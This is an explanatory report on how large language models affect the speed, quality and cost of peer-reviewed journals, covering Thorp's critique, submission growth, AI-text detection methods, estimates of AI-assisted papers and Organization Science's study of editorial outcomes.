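# AI in Scientific Publishing: Effects on the Speed, Quality and Cost of Peer-Reviewed Journals

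## What journals do, and the claim that AI makes it slower, worse and more expensive

A peer-reviewed journal publishes a research paper only after specialists outside the journal have examined it. These specialists, called reviewers or referees, advise the editors, who decide whether to publish. Funders and universities rely on peer-reviewed publications when they award grants and promotions, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities*.

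Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write and analyse text on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Authors now use them to draft and polish papers, and some reviewers use them to write reports. Publishers use them to sort and check submissions, along with older software that they also market as AI. In July 2026 Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the journal Science, argued that AI is making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Large publishers and many researchers expect the opposite.

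### From draft to publication

Universities and grants pay for the time authors spend on a paper. Journals pay authors nothing, and some charge them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) sorted over half a million chatbot messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. OpenAI ran the study on people who had enrolled in its own plan for researchers, so they are probably keener on AI than most scientists. Editors call a paper AI-assisted when an LLM wrote or rewrote any of its text. Many authors post a draft publicly as a preprint before any journal has looked at it.

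Submitting a paper is quick. PLOS Biology, a life-sciences journal, asks only for a PDF, a cover letter and any supporting files, and its *Editorial and Peer Review Process* estimates that this takes under ten minutes. Authors must confirm that no other journal is considering the paper. Many journals also require authors to disclose which AI tools they used and what for.

Journal staff then check the paperwork, which covers competing interests, funding, ethics rules and a statement of where the data are. Some journals do this when the manuscript arrives, but PLOS Biology waits until its editors have shown interest. Publishers also run software over the manuscript at this stage. Springer Nature, one of the largest publishers, reports in *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026) that in 2025 its own tools picked out 25,000 papers with problems such as manipulated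 images, fake references and fabricated text.

Next an editor decides whether the paper deserves review. If not, the editor rejects it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Some editors are employees of the journal, and others are researchers who handle papers alongside a university post, usually for a small fee or none. ASAPbio (2021), a group that promotes openness in life-science publishing, calls them professional and academic editors. PLOS Biology uses both. Its staff editors give 60% of research submissions a first answer within five days and 80% within a week, and the academic editors they consult get two to three working days, according to PLOS Biology's *Initial Evaluation*, a guide for those academic editors. At Science, staff editors with a doctorate and postdoctoral experience take advice from a board of practising scientists, according to Science's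 *Review process*. In 2025, Springer Nature's editors used an AI tool on nearly half a million manuscripts to help them judge whether the papers rested on sound science.

If the paper passes this stage, the editor looks for reviewers, normally at least two. Researchers often decline or never answer, so a long list of candidates helps. PLOS Biology, for example, asks its academic editors to suggest seven to ten names. Springer Nature uses software to speed up the search, and it made over 400,000 reviewer suggestions in 2025.

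Reviewers typically volunteer. PLOS Biology gives them 14 days to write a report, then shows each reviewer the others' reports and allows two working days for comments. Reviewers' use of AI at this stage has largely been their own choice. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in 2025 and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. Several large publishers forbid reviewers to upload unpublished manuscripts to AI tools.

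The editors weigh the reports and reject the paper, accept it or invite the authors to revise and resubmit, which may mean new experiments and a second round of review. After acceptance, paid staff prepare the article for publication. Libraries cover the cost through subscriptions, or the author or funder pays an article processing charge, the fee for publishing in an open-access journal. Publishers have also begun to use AI in preparing articles, both for quality control and for the data that help readers find them, though *AI Is Moving Through Publishing Workflows Faster Than the Record Can Follow*, an editorial in the trade publication Knowledgespeak, describes the spread as uneven.

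Authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, where a second set of volunteers has to review it from scratch unless the first journal passes on its reports. Springer Nature's software made over half a million recommendations for such transfers in 2025, 40% more than the year before.

### Thorp's argument

Thorp's editorial, *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), is subtitled "Slower, worse, and more expensive". The phrase reverses a management saying, popularised by Daniel Goldin as head of NASA in the 1990s, that technology should make products faster, better and cheaper. Thorp allows that the approach had some success in aerospace, but he finds a closer precedent for AI in Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer whose *The Principles of Scientific Management* encouraged companies to watch their workers closely and push them harder. Thorp writes that knowledge and decision-making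 passed from workers to managers, and the profits went to those at the top.

Thorp sees the beginnings of the same thing in publishing. He argues that publishers who care about the scientific record must have people check AI-generated papers rigorously. This creates bottlenecks that take still more human effort to clear, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. Thorp notes that Taylor's methods date from a period when machines were raising productivity, so the comparison is mostly relevant to who bears the strain. His claim that AI makes journals slower and more expensive therefore depends on the argument about bottlenecks.

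Thorp had made the historical case more fully some months before in a newsletter essay, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*. Over thirty years of university and journal management, salespeople promised him that a series of technologies would save money and labour. These included laptops in classrooms, Photoshop for scientific figures, free online courses, online journals, and the accounting and health-record systems on which he spent up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Each time, he writes, the salespeople were half-right, because he could do more but paid a great deal and needed extra people to keep the systems working. Online publication was supposed to end journals, but it made commercial publishers bigger and more profitable.

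Thorp signed the contracts, so his testimony deserves some weight. But it is a list that one manager chose from memory, and it doesn't separate total cost from cost per paper. An institution that spends more and does more may still pay less for each thing it does. Thorp's experience suggests that a journal's total bill will rise, but it doesn't show what will happen to the bill per paper.

Thorp says software tools make the papers in Science better. The journal has long used them to find plagiarised text, and it can now catch more altered images and check that authors have posted adequate supporting data. But he disputes that the tools bring savings, because someone has to license the software, read its reports and deal with any problems it finds. In his first Science editorial of 2026, he wrote that using AI and evaluating its output "require more human effort, not less", as quoted by Phelan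 in the publisher's news release *First Editorial of 2026*.

Thorp can say that AI makes Science better and publishing worse because he is talking about two different bodies of work. The papers in his own journals improve because his staff spend more on each one. He thinks the wider literature is getting worse because bad AI summaries mislead readers, AI-written text and images get into papers, and reviewers who rely on AI miss faults. He says the Science journals, a small family, are less susceptible to these problems than others, but not immune.

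Thorp gives few figures. The passage of the July editorial that describes the bottleneck gives no cost per paper or number of days lost, and the essay's evidence on expense is that he has to ask for the money. The extra labour might also shrink. Science has been testing software that fills in a reporting checklist for authors, but it still takes too much human work for the journals to use it on every paper. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, a case study from the publishers' trade association, reports a plan to automate the checklist fully in about six months. If that succeeds, some of the extra work will have been temporary. Thorp, who has heard many times that "this time is different", says he will stay sceptical until he sees hard evidence that knowledge work is getting cheaper.

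### The case for AI

Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, told the magazine Undark that AI could improve "the quality, efficiency, and inclusivity" of scholarly communication. Inclusivity is the most concrete of the three. International journals mostly publish in English, which puts researchers who write it badly at a disadvantage, however good their research is. Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist who edits the journal JAMA+AI, calls the tools "a game changer" for some authors, particularly non-native speakers, in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026). This is compatible with Thorp's argument.

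The hope that AI will make peer review more efficient rests partly on a shortage of reviewers. Perlis has found it harder to recruit them since the pandemic, and thinks that letting them use AI could widen the pool of people able to help. Elsevier, another of the largest publishers, does not let reviewers put manuscripts into AI tools, but its director of generative AI, Alina Helsloot, says in *Rethinking peer review in the AI era with responsibility and transparency* (Panda, 2025) that the tools could make reviewing more efficient if people stay in charge. Springer Nature says its software already helps editors and reviewers make better and faster decisions. Its figures do not establish this, because they show how often people used each tool and how many rated the publisher's reviewing platform good or excellent (70% of editors, 81% of reviewers), but not how quickly or how well they made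 decisions. Neither Thorp nor Springer Nature offers a before-and-after comparison of waiting times.

Optimists about quality can point to an experiment at AAAI-26, a large computer-science conference that reviews full papers as journals do. The organisers supplied AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. They report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the AI reviews cost less than a dollar a paper and that authors, reviewers and organisers, in 5,834 survey responses, preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The cost covers only computing, which OpenAI donated, and excludes people's time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), also from computer science, is more cautious. It compares LLM reviews with human ones and finds that they widen the range of problems raised, but that LLMs are still unsuitable as autonomous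 reviewers. It recommends giving LLMs the laborious parts and saving scarce human reviewers for questions of novelty and significance.

Researchers are divided on whether AI helps or harms peer review. When the physics publisher IOP Publishing asked them, 35% expected harm and 29% expected benefit, according to *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (2026). They are much more positive about its effect on their own work. In a survey of more than 2,400 researchers by the publisher Wiley, 85% said AI had made them more efficient, and nearly three-quarters said it had improved both the quantity and the quality of what they produce, as Knowledgespeak's *AI adoption among researchers has reached 84% as expectations undergo major adjustment* reports. Both results can be right, because the first survey asked about peer review and the second about researchers' own work.

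### What would count as slower, worse and more expensive

The natural measure of speed is the time from submission to decision, but it can mislead. A desk rejection at PLOS Biology usually takes a week or less, while a reviewed paper waits about two weeks for the reviewers' reports, plus the time it takes to find reviewers. A journal that starts rejecting more papers at the first screen can therefore report a shorter average wait even if every reviewed paper takes longer than before. Rejecting a paper and inviting a new version can also restart the clock. Useful figures separate desk rejections from reviewed papers and include the whole time to the final decision as well as the time to the first.

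"Worse" has at least two meanings. Papers may contain more errors, such as false results or references to works that do not exist, or they may be free of error but have little merit. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes the second kind in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026). She says AI gives articles a sheen, so they sound better while the argument underneath "isn't quite there". In a reply to Wexler, *LLMs and the work of science*, the researcher Bresnahan (2026) accepts the problem but argues that an LLM's involvement is, by itself, very weak evidence of whether research is good. Bresnahan would judge research by whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether others can reproduce the work. That seems right, and it means that a count of AI-assisted papers does not measure quality. Submissions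 can also get worse without published papers getting worse, if editors and reviewers catch the weaker ones, but catching them takes time and money.

Expense here includes both money and unpaid hours. Journals spend money on software licences and on the staff who read the reports. Most of the unpaid hours come from reviewers and academic editors, and they don't appear in any publisher's accounts. A journal can cut its own spending by leaving more work to volunteers, but this saves nothing for the system as a whole. An open-access journal collects its fee only on accepted papers but has to handle every submission, so a growing number of rejections raises the cost of each paper it publishes.

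In *Artificial Intelligence in Scholarly Publishing*, Sarah Hands (2026), chief operating officer of the editorial company PA EDitorial, warns about the habit of measuring what is easy to count, such as speed and productivity. A tool that saves time at one step, Hands writes, may create work at another. According to SciELO's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI*, an editorial in the journal ACS Nano made a similar complaint about AI-generated reviews, whose "false efficiencies" overwhelm the editors who must read them.

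This is why a gain for one author can be a loss for everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and sends half of them to two reviewers each, who spend six hours on a report. The reviewers give 6,000 hours in total. Now suppose AI helps authors submit 1,500 papers and helps reviewers finish a report in four hours. Authors and reviewers save time on each paper, but the reviewers still give 6,000 hours, and the editors, who have had no help, must read 50% more papers. If the extra 500 papers are good, science gains a lot for the editors' extra work. If they are weak, the authors have used the time they saved to make work for other people.

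The example assumes that editors cannot tell at a glance which of the new papers are weak, and some editors say that this has become harder. Lemire (2026), who edits an established journal, argues in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* that a finished manuscript used to show that somebody had thought it worth the massive effort of writing, but no longer does. De Vaan, who was part of a group that compared preprints from before and after LLMs, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that evaluators face more articles, and weaker ones that look very good from the outside. The essay *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares the push for more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the hold-up is a toll booth.

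The strain on journals predates LLMs, however. According to the same essay, the number of published papers doubles every 12 years, and Perlis dates the shortage of reviewers to the pandemic. If a journal takes longer to decide in 2026 than it did in 2021, AI is therefore not necessarily the cause. To show that it is, researchers have to compare papers with and without AI assistance, or journals with and without a given tool, or, best of all, run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Much of the best experimental evidence comes from computer-science conferences. Because conferences work to a fixed calendar, their trials can reveal a good deal about errors and the quality of reviews but very little about how long journals keep authors waiting.

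## How AI has changed the number of papers submitted

Journals are receiving many more papers than they did a few years ago. ScholarOne, a platform journals use to manage submissions and peer review, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. The year before, growth was 17%. The figures come from *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), by Josh Dahl, who runs the platform.

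Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. Those with fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 81% more, while those with over 1,500 received 20% more. Dahl thinks this could be ordinary growth, or authors could be sending low-effort, AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them. The 81% probably exaggerates the difference, because Dahl sorted the journals by their 2025 numbers, so the smallest group includes some that had a quiet spell and would have recovered anyway. A journal that goes from 10 papers a quarter to 18 has only eight more to read, while one that grows by 20% from 1,500 has 300 more, though the small journal may have only a part-time editor.

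Editors are rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. Between 2022 and 2025, these desk rejections rose by 72% on ScholarOne, while decisions of all kinds rose by 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for each acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Together, these figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%. Dahl treats the desk-rejection rate as a reasonable proxy for quality, but it is a rough one, because editors who can't find enough reviewers have a reason to reject decent papers too.

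The journal Cyberpsychology, which covers the psychology of life online, received 780 submissions in 2025, 55% more than in 2024, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026). But its editors sent 100 of them to reviewers, compared with 93 the year before. Another 507 arrived in the first half of 2026, when the share rejected without review rose from 87% to 91%, and the editors then closed submissions for the summer. They don't say how many of the papers were AI-assisted, but they rejected 9% of the 2025 submissions because of references that an LLM had apparently made up.

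An editor at the Open Journal of Astrophysics describes something similar without giving numbers. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), the editor does not object to competent scientists using LLMs to work faster, but says much of the journal's increase in submissions comes from people using them to produce plausible but flawed articles very quickly.

To find out how much of the rise is due to AI, researchers need to know which papers had AI help and whether the people who use it write more.

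### How researchers detect AI in text

LLMs favour certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal", which suddenly became much more common in research papers after ChatGPT came out. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) searched biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped in this way and found 379, all related to style rather than subject matter. This method does not need a sample of AI-written text, which might not resemble what researchers produce with an LLM.

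Some of the same researchers have since used the word counts to estimate how many papers had AI help. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) drew on 1.2 million open-access papers to measure how often each word appeared from 2018 to 2022, then extended the trend to predict how often it would have appeared without LLMs. In December 2025, for example, they expected 33% of abstracts to contain "these", but 50% did.

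If an LLM put "these" into every abstract it touched, the share of AI-assisted abstracts would be

(observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

which is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%. LLMs don't use the word every time, so the true share must be higher. To get closer to it, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contain at least one word from a large group. The larger the group, the more likely it is that an AI-assisted paper contains one of its words, although a group that is too large also catches almost every paper that people wrote unaided. They chose the group that gave the highest reliable figure. When they tried the method on simulated papers, it came within two percentage points of the right answer.

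Liang and colleagues (2025) used another method. They compared the words in real papers with samples of human and AI writing, then estimated what mixture of the two would produce them. The result depends on which LLM produces the samples and what the researchers ask it to do. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies using this type of method on computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the AI share at 35% and 18%.

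None of these methods can show whether an individual paper was written with an LLM. An author who writes "delve" may have learned the word from LLMs without using one to write the paper. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that speakers said "delve" and "meticulous" more often after ChatGPT's release.

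AI-text detectors score individual texts. According to the research group Epoch AI, which compared three commercial detectors, GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much this varies through the text, while Pangram and Originality.ai use models trained to tell human and AI writing apart. The best detectors rarely mislabel human writing as AI-generated, and Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages. Open-source detectors can be far worse, and some mislabel up to 78% of human text, according to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI).

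Even good detectors often flag text that an LLM has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and neither flagged any of the originals. After an LLM had lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Many journals allow such editing, so an editor can't tell from a flag whether the author broke a rule. After a further rewrite to make the AI text sound human, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of cases, so authors who want to hide AI writing usually can.

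These errors matter much less when estimating the share of AI-assisted papers across a whole journal. If Pangram flags 32% of a journal's submissions, catches 64% of AI-edited papers and never flags one written without AI, then about half of the submissions had AI help. But the editor can't identify all of them, because about a quarter of the papers that Pangram didn't flag also had AI help.

### How many papers show signs of AI

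Three large studies from 2026 estimate how many papers were written with help from an LLM. The broadest, *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, analysed 7.3 million articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLOS and scored each one on how often it used 228 words that suggest LLM use. Holzwarth and colleagues studied biomedical papers. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) analysed 207,111 astronomy preprints.

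| Study | Texts | 2024 | 2025 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siler | Articles from four publishers | 36% | 57% | – |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy preprints | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |

All of these count a paper as AI-assisted whether an LLM wrote most of it or tidied one section. Siler found articles ranging from those with faint traces of AI-generated text to those that were mostly or entirely AI-generated.

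The researchers disagree about method. Holzwarth and colleagues think Siler's estimate of 57% is too low, because the calculation assumes that people and LLMs never use the telltale words at similar rates. Saad and Ting tested Holzwarth's method on astronomy papers, using words that no LLM has a reason to prefer, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". The result should have been roughly zero, but it suggested that LLMs had been used on 51% of papers, more than the 47% the method gave for the real telltale words. This happened because astronomy papers have grown from a median of about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

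This is a serious objection to the 89%, but Holzwarth and colleagues also ran their method on 255-word passages, which removes most of the effect of length. The result for December 2025 was still 68% for passages from the discussion section and 67% for abstracts. Roughly two-thirds is therefore a safer minimum estimate for biomedicine at the end of 2025. It is consistent with a mid-2025 Wiley survey in which over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs to help with writing.

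Saad and Ting avoid the problem of length by counting how often the words occur relative to the amount of text. They also account for authors learning to avoid the best-known ones. The use of "delve" has fallen since 2024, and telltale words were 3.5 times as common in AI-assisted astronomy papers as in unassisted ones in 2023 but only 1.5 times as common by 2026. To keep their estimate steady as these words become less distinctive, they calibrate it on 392 papers whose authors said they had used an LLM. The weakest part of their method is the guess about how often astronomers would use these words today if LLMs did not exist. Different guesses raise the 2025 figure from 54% to as much as 80%, and no version of the analysis puts it below 36%.

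LLMs now help write most papers in at least two large fields. The number of additional papers can't be worked out from this, because the figure counts papers that would never have been finished without an LLM together with papers that would have been written anyway and used one only to fix the grammar.

### Do authors who use AI produce more papers?

The best evidence that they do comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the comparison of preprints that De Vaan worked on. The team collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

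To detect AI assistance, the team had an older OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its word choices differed from the originals. They then scored later abstracts by how closely they resembled the rewritten ones. They counted an author as having adopted LLMs from the first abstract that scored above a threshold. They left out papers on AI because that field was growing rapidly for other reasons.

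They then tracked how many preprints 168,553 authors posted each month from January 2022 to July 2024. For each adopter, they compared the change in output after adoption with the change over the same period among similar authors who had not adopted. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of pandemic restrictions.

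Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The team also guessed from names and institutions who was likely to be a native speaker of English. This is a crude guide to anyone's English, but the differences are large:

| Server | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
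| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

This is the pattern to expect if LLMs save time mainly by making it easier to write in English. It also matches Holzwarth and colleagues' finding that the share of AI-assisted papers in 2025 was highest in South Korea (85%) and China (82%), compared with 28% in the UK.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't prove LLMs caused the rise. Authors chose whether to use them, and more ambitious authors may have started sooner. The detector can only date an author's adoption to a month in which the author posted something, so the recorded date tends to fall in a productive period, which makes the effect look larger. Authors who heavily edit LLM text probably make it look smaller, because the detector misses them and they end up in the comparison group. When the team tried other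 detectors and thresholds, the size of the rise changed but it never disappeared. All the data come from 2024 or earlier, when LLMs were much weaker than they are now.

### Why polished writing no longer helps editors

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether a paper's writing is still a guide to its merit. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard readability formula, which rates text with longer words and sentences as more complex. They counted a preprint posted since 2023 as higher quality if it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

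More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI assistance, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. This held on all three servers, and also when the team counted promotional language instead of long words.

Publication by June 2024 is a flawed test because preprints posted that spring had hardly any time to get through peer review, though the analysis adjusted for the month of posting. A second test avoids this problem by using reviewers' scores. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that reviews full papers as journals do, publishes the reviews of every submission, including those it rejects. Among the 7,243 papers submitted for its 2024 meeting, complex writing was associated with higher reviewer scores when people had written the paper unaided, and with lower scores when an LLM had helped.

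AI-assisted writing makes the first screen of submissions harder. An editor who has a few minutes for each new paper will naturally take careful, sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. Before LLMs, such writing was on average a sign of a stronger paper, but among AI-assisted papers it is now a sign of a weaker one. Because editors cannot reliably tell which papers are AI-assisted, the writing becomes nearly useless as a guide. They have to look at the methods and results instead, which takes longer, and they have more papers to screen. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt less well-known researchers, including many who have gained most from LLMs.

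### Other explanations for the rise

Research output was already growing. If the number of published papers doubles every 12 years, according to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, it grows by about 6% a year, or 19% over three years. ScholarOne's decisions rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025, which leaves a further rise of about 20% to explain. If half of all authors had started using LLMs by then and each wrote 36% to 60% more papers, as Kusumegi and colleagues' figures suggest, submissions would have risen by a further 18% to 30%. By this very rough calculation, AI could account for the whole excess, though the calculation overstates the effect if authors are simply adding their names to more of each other's papers. Acceptances on ScholarOne rose by about 5% a year, close to the old trend in published papers.

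Some of the growth comes from resubmissions. ScholarOne counts submissions, so a paper rejected by three of its journals and accepted by a fourth counts four times. As desk rejections rise, more authors submit elsewhere, so submissions can rise even if no one writes a new paper. No one has published figures that separate new manuscripts from resubmitted ones, but resubmissions could account for a substantial part of the 33% growth.

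Pressure to publish is the other familiar explanation. Dahl thinks that unstable funding and insecure careers push researchers to produce more, especially in countries where academic posts are scarcest. But this pressure has existed for decades, and it would have had to increase suddenly to double the growth rate in a year. Kusumegi and colleagues' non-adopters presumably felt it too. It does help explain why researchers whose jobs depend on the number of papers they publish would use the time an LLM saves them to write another one. Spitzer (2026), in *The emerging submission crisis in behavioral science*, also considers automated experiments and the growing supply of large public datasets, and concludes that writing with LLMs is the main cause of the surge in behavioral science. Spitzer's evidence is personal observation and conversations with colleagues, but Cyberpsychology's editors cite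 the paper, along with an editorial in Organization Science, as a sign that other journals have the same problem.

Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or mass-produced papers, would also prefer small journals with little screening, so they could explain some of the 81%. They are less likely to explain the rise in preprints, because their customers are usually paying for a journal publication. Dahl suspects that ordinary researchers matter more. Hiring a paper mill means finding a seller, paying and knowing that it is wrong, whereas a researcher who has an LLM draft a paper can feel that the ideas are still their own. But LLMs also make it cheaper for mills to produce papers, so AI is responsible for some of the mills' submissions too.

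## Whether AI-assisted manuscripts are better or worse

More submissions are good for a journal if the extra papers are as strong as the ones it already receives. Checking this requires both the rejected and the published papers, which usually only the journal has. In *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), four editors of Organization Science, a leading management journal, used their access to study the journal's submissions. They conclude that AI and the pressure to publish are together bringing the journal more research but not better research. Their figures clearly show that heavily AI-assisted papers do badly with editors, but it is much harder to tell whether AI is what makes those papers weak.

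### What Organization Science found

The editors collected all 6,957 new manuscripts that arrived between January 2021 and February 2026 and scored the abstracts with the detector Pangram, from 0% for entirely human writing to 100% for entirely AI. They also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts to check whether the abstract scores reflected the whole paper. Papers with heavily AI-written abstracts usually had AI text in every section, but some papers with little AI text in the abstract had a lot in the body. The lowest-scoring group therefore includes some papers with a lot of AI text, which probably makes the groups look more alike than they are.

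The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the earlier period as pre-ChatGPT, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about halfway through it. If authors were already using LLMs to submit more papers in 2023, the rise since before ChatGPT is larger than 42%.

Meanwhile the number of papers with little or no AI text fell, so the number of AI-assisted papers rose by more than the total. The editors take this as evidence that AI caused the increase, although some of the AI-assisted papers would have been submitted anyway.

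The table shows the outcomes of papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. The last column, calculated from the editors' counts, excludes papers still waiting for a decision.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise and resubmit | Invited, among reviewed papers with a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 23% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24% |
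| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15% |

Editors desk-rejected 62% of the papers that scored above 30% and 43% of those below. The gap is 19 percentage points, although Gartenberg and colleagues describe it as nearly 30.

The drop in invitations from 11.9% to 3.2% is partly due to timing. Of the 144 papers in the top group that went to reviewers, 46 had received neither a rejection nor an invitation, probably because many had arrived recently. In the lowest group, only 97 of the 1,550 papers sent to reviewers were still undecided. Among the reviewed papers with a decision, 23% in the lowest group and 15% in the top group received invitations. Most heavily AI-assisted papers fail at the first screen, and those that pass it do somewhat worse than the rest.

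These papers might do badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as coming from different countries or being assigned to stricter editors. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore used regressions to control for when each paper arrived, which editor handled it, how readable its abstract was and whether all its authors worked in non-English-speaking countries. Editors were 19 percentage points more likely to desk-reject a paper with an all-AI abstract than one with no AI text. Before the researchers controlled for where the authors worked, the gap was 27 points. Among papers that went to reviewers, editors were 7 points more likely to reject those with all-AI abstracts, though that regression did not control for readability.

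The editors of Organization Science also tested whether pressure to publish plays a part. Many business schools base promotions on the number of papers a researcher has in a fixed list of journals, and some pay bonuses for them. The University of Texas at Dallas introduced one of the best-known lists in 2005, with 24 journals including Organization Science. In a follow-up essay, *More Versus Better, Part III*, the editors argue that counting papers used to work tolerably well because a paper in a top journal took years of work. AI greatly reduces the work needed to produce a paper, but the reward for each one stays the same.

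Schools don't announce these incentives, so the editors inferred them. They picked 48 schools whose output in the listed journals had risen by more than the median after 2005, and paired each with a school that had published about as much before the list but responded less to it. After ChatGPT came out, the responsive schools' submissions to Organization Science grew by about 1.2 more papers per school per year than the paired schools' submissions. All of the difference came from papers that scored above 15% for AI. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrinks by a third and is only marginally significant. The editors call the measure noisy. The comparison may also partly reflect growth, since a school may have published more after 2005 because it was hiring.

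### Does AI make a paper weaker?

The regressions compare papers by different people. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, some with a lot of AI text and some with little, the AI score no longer had a statistically significant link to the editors' decisions. They discuss this mainly in an endnote. Thiel, a management researcher at EDHEC Business School, thinks it could have been the main finding (*In defense of more and better AI*, 2026). Thiel takes this to mean that the rejections depend entirely on who uses AI heavily, not on AI itself.

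That claim is slightly too strong. A comparison within authors gets no information from people who submitted only once, so it has less data and can miss a real effect. But it does remove the best evidence that AI harms papers. The remaining evidence is consistent with a simpler explanation, that people with weaker papers rely on AI more.

The editors reply that it makes little difference to the journal whether AI makes papers worse or helps weak authors submit more of them, since it gets too many weak AI-assisted papers either way. That is true of their workload, but the cause affects what journals should do. Suppose an author writes mediocre papers with or without an LLM, but can now finish three a year instead of one. None of the papers is worse than it would have been, yet the average submission gets worse because this author sends in three times as many. In this case, a ban on AI would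 reduce the number of weak papers without improving any of them.

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why heavy AI use and weak papers might go together. Authors may turn to an LLM as a last resort, hoping that polish will hide a lack of work. Or they may accept what it writes without thinking hard about it, which the psychology literature has begun to call "cognitive surrender". In the second case, AI makes the paper worse. According to the follow-up essay, this might happen because writing is a form of thinking, and authors who skip the struggle of putting an argument into words lose the chance to notice its flaws. The same-author comparison counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

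Editors may also reject AI-assisted manuscripts because they dislike the style. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were unlikely to recognise AI writing during most of the period, but they did not test this. If some editors recognised it and held it against the authors, the rejection rates partly reflect the editors' attitudes to AI writing.

Light use of AI did not appear to hurt a paper's chances. Papers that scored between 15% and 30% on Pangram did slightly better than those below 15% at both stages, though the difference in invitations is small enough to be chance. A low score can come from an author who avoided AI or from one who rewrote most of what it produced. For their own article, the editors used an LLM to outline sections, find better phrasing and write the analysis code, then revised the text extensively by hand, and the result scored 8.8%. The score is therefore a better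 measure of how much AI text remains after revision than of how much help the author had.

Thiel makes a related objection to the 30% line, which the editors chose themselves. The editors describe papers above it as ones in which the author has handed over substantial control. Thiel points out that researchers can work out an argument in full and then have an LLM write the prose, so a paper whose ideas are entirely their own would get a high score. Thiel suspects that the 30–70% group contains a fair number of these papers, but has no data to show it.

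### Is AI writing harder to read?

The editors also say that AI has made the writing itself worse. Their main measure is Flesch Reading Ease, a formula from the 1940s in which a higher score means an easier text:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In January 2026 the average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021, and abstracts with more AI text scored lower than those with less.

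This readability score is crude. An abstract that gains one syllable for every ten words loses about 8.5 points, even if a specialist finds it no harder to follow. "Organization" has five syllables, so a clear abstract in this field starts at a disadvantage. Results on the other measures were mixed. AI text had more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", but less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail.

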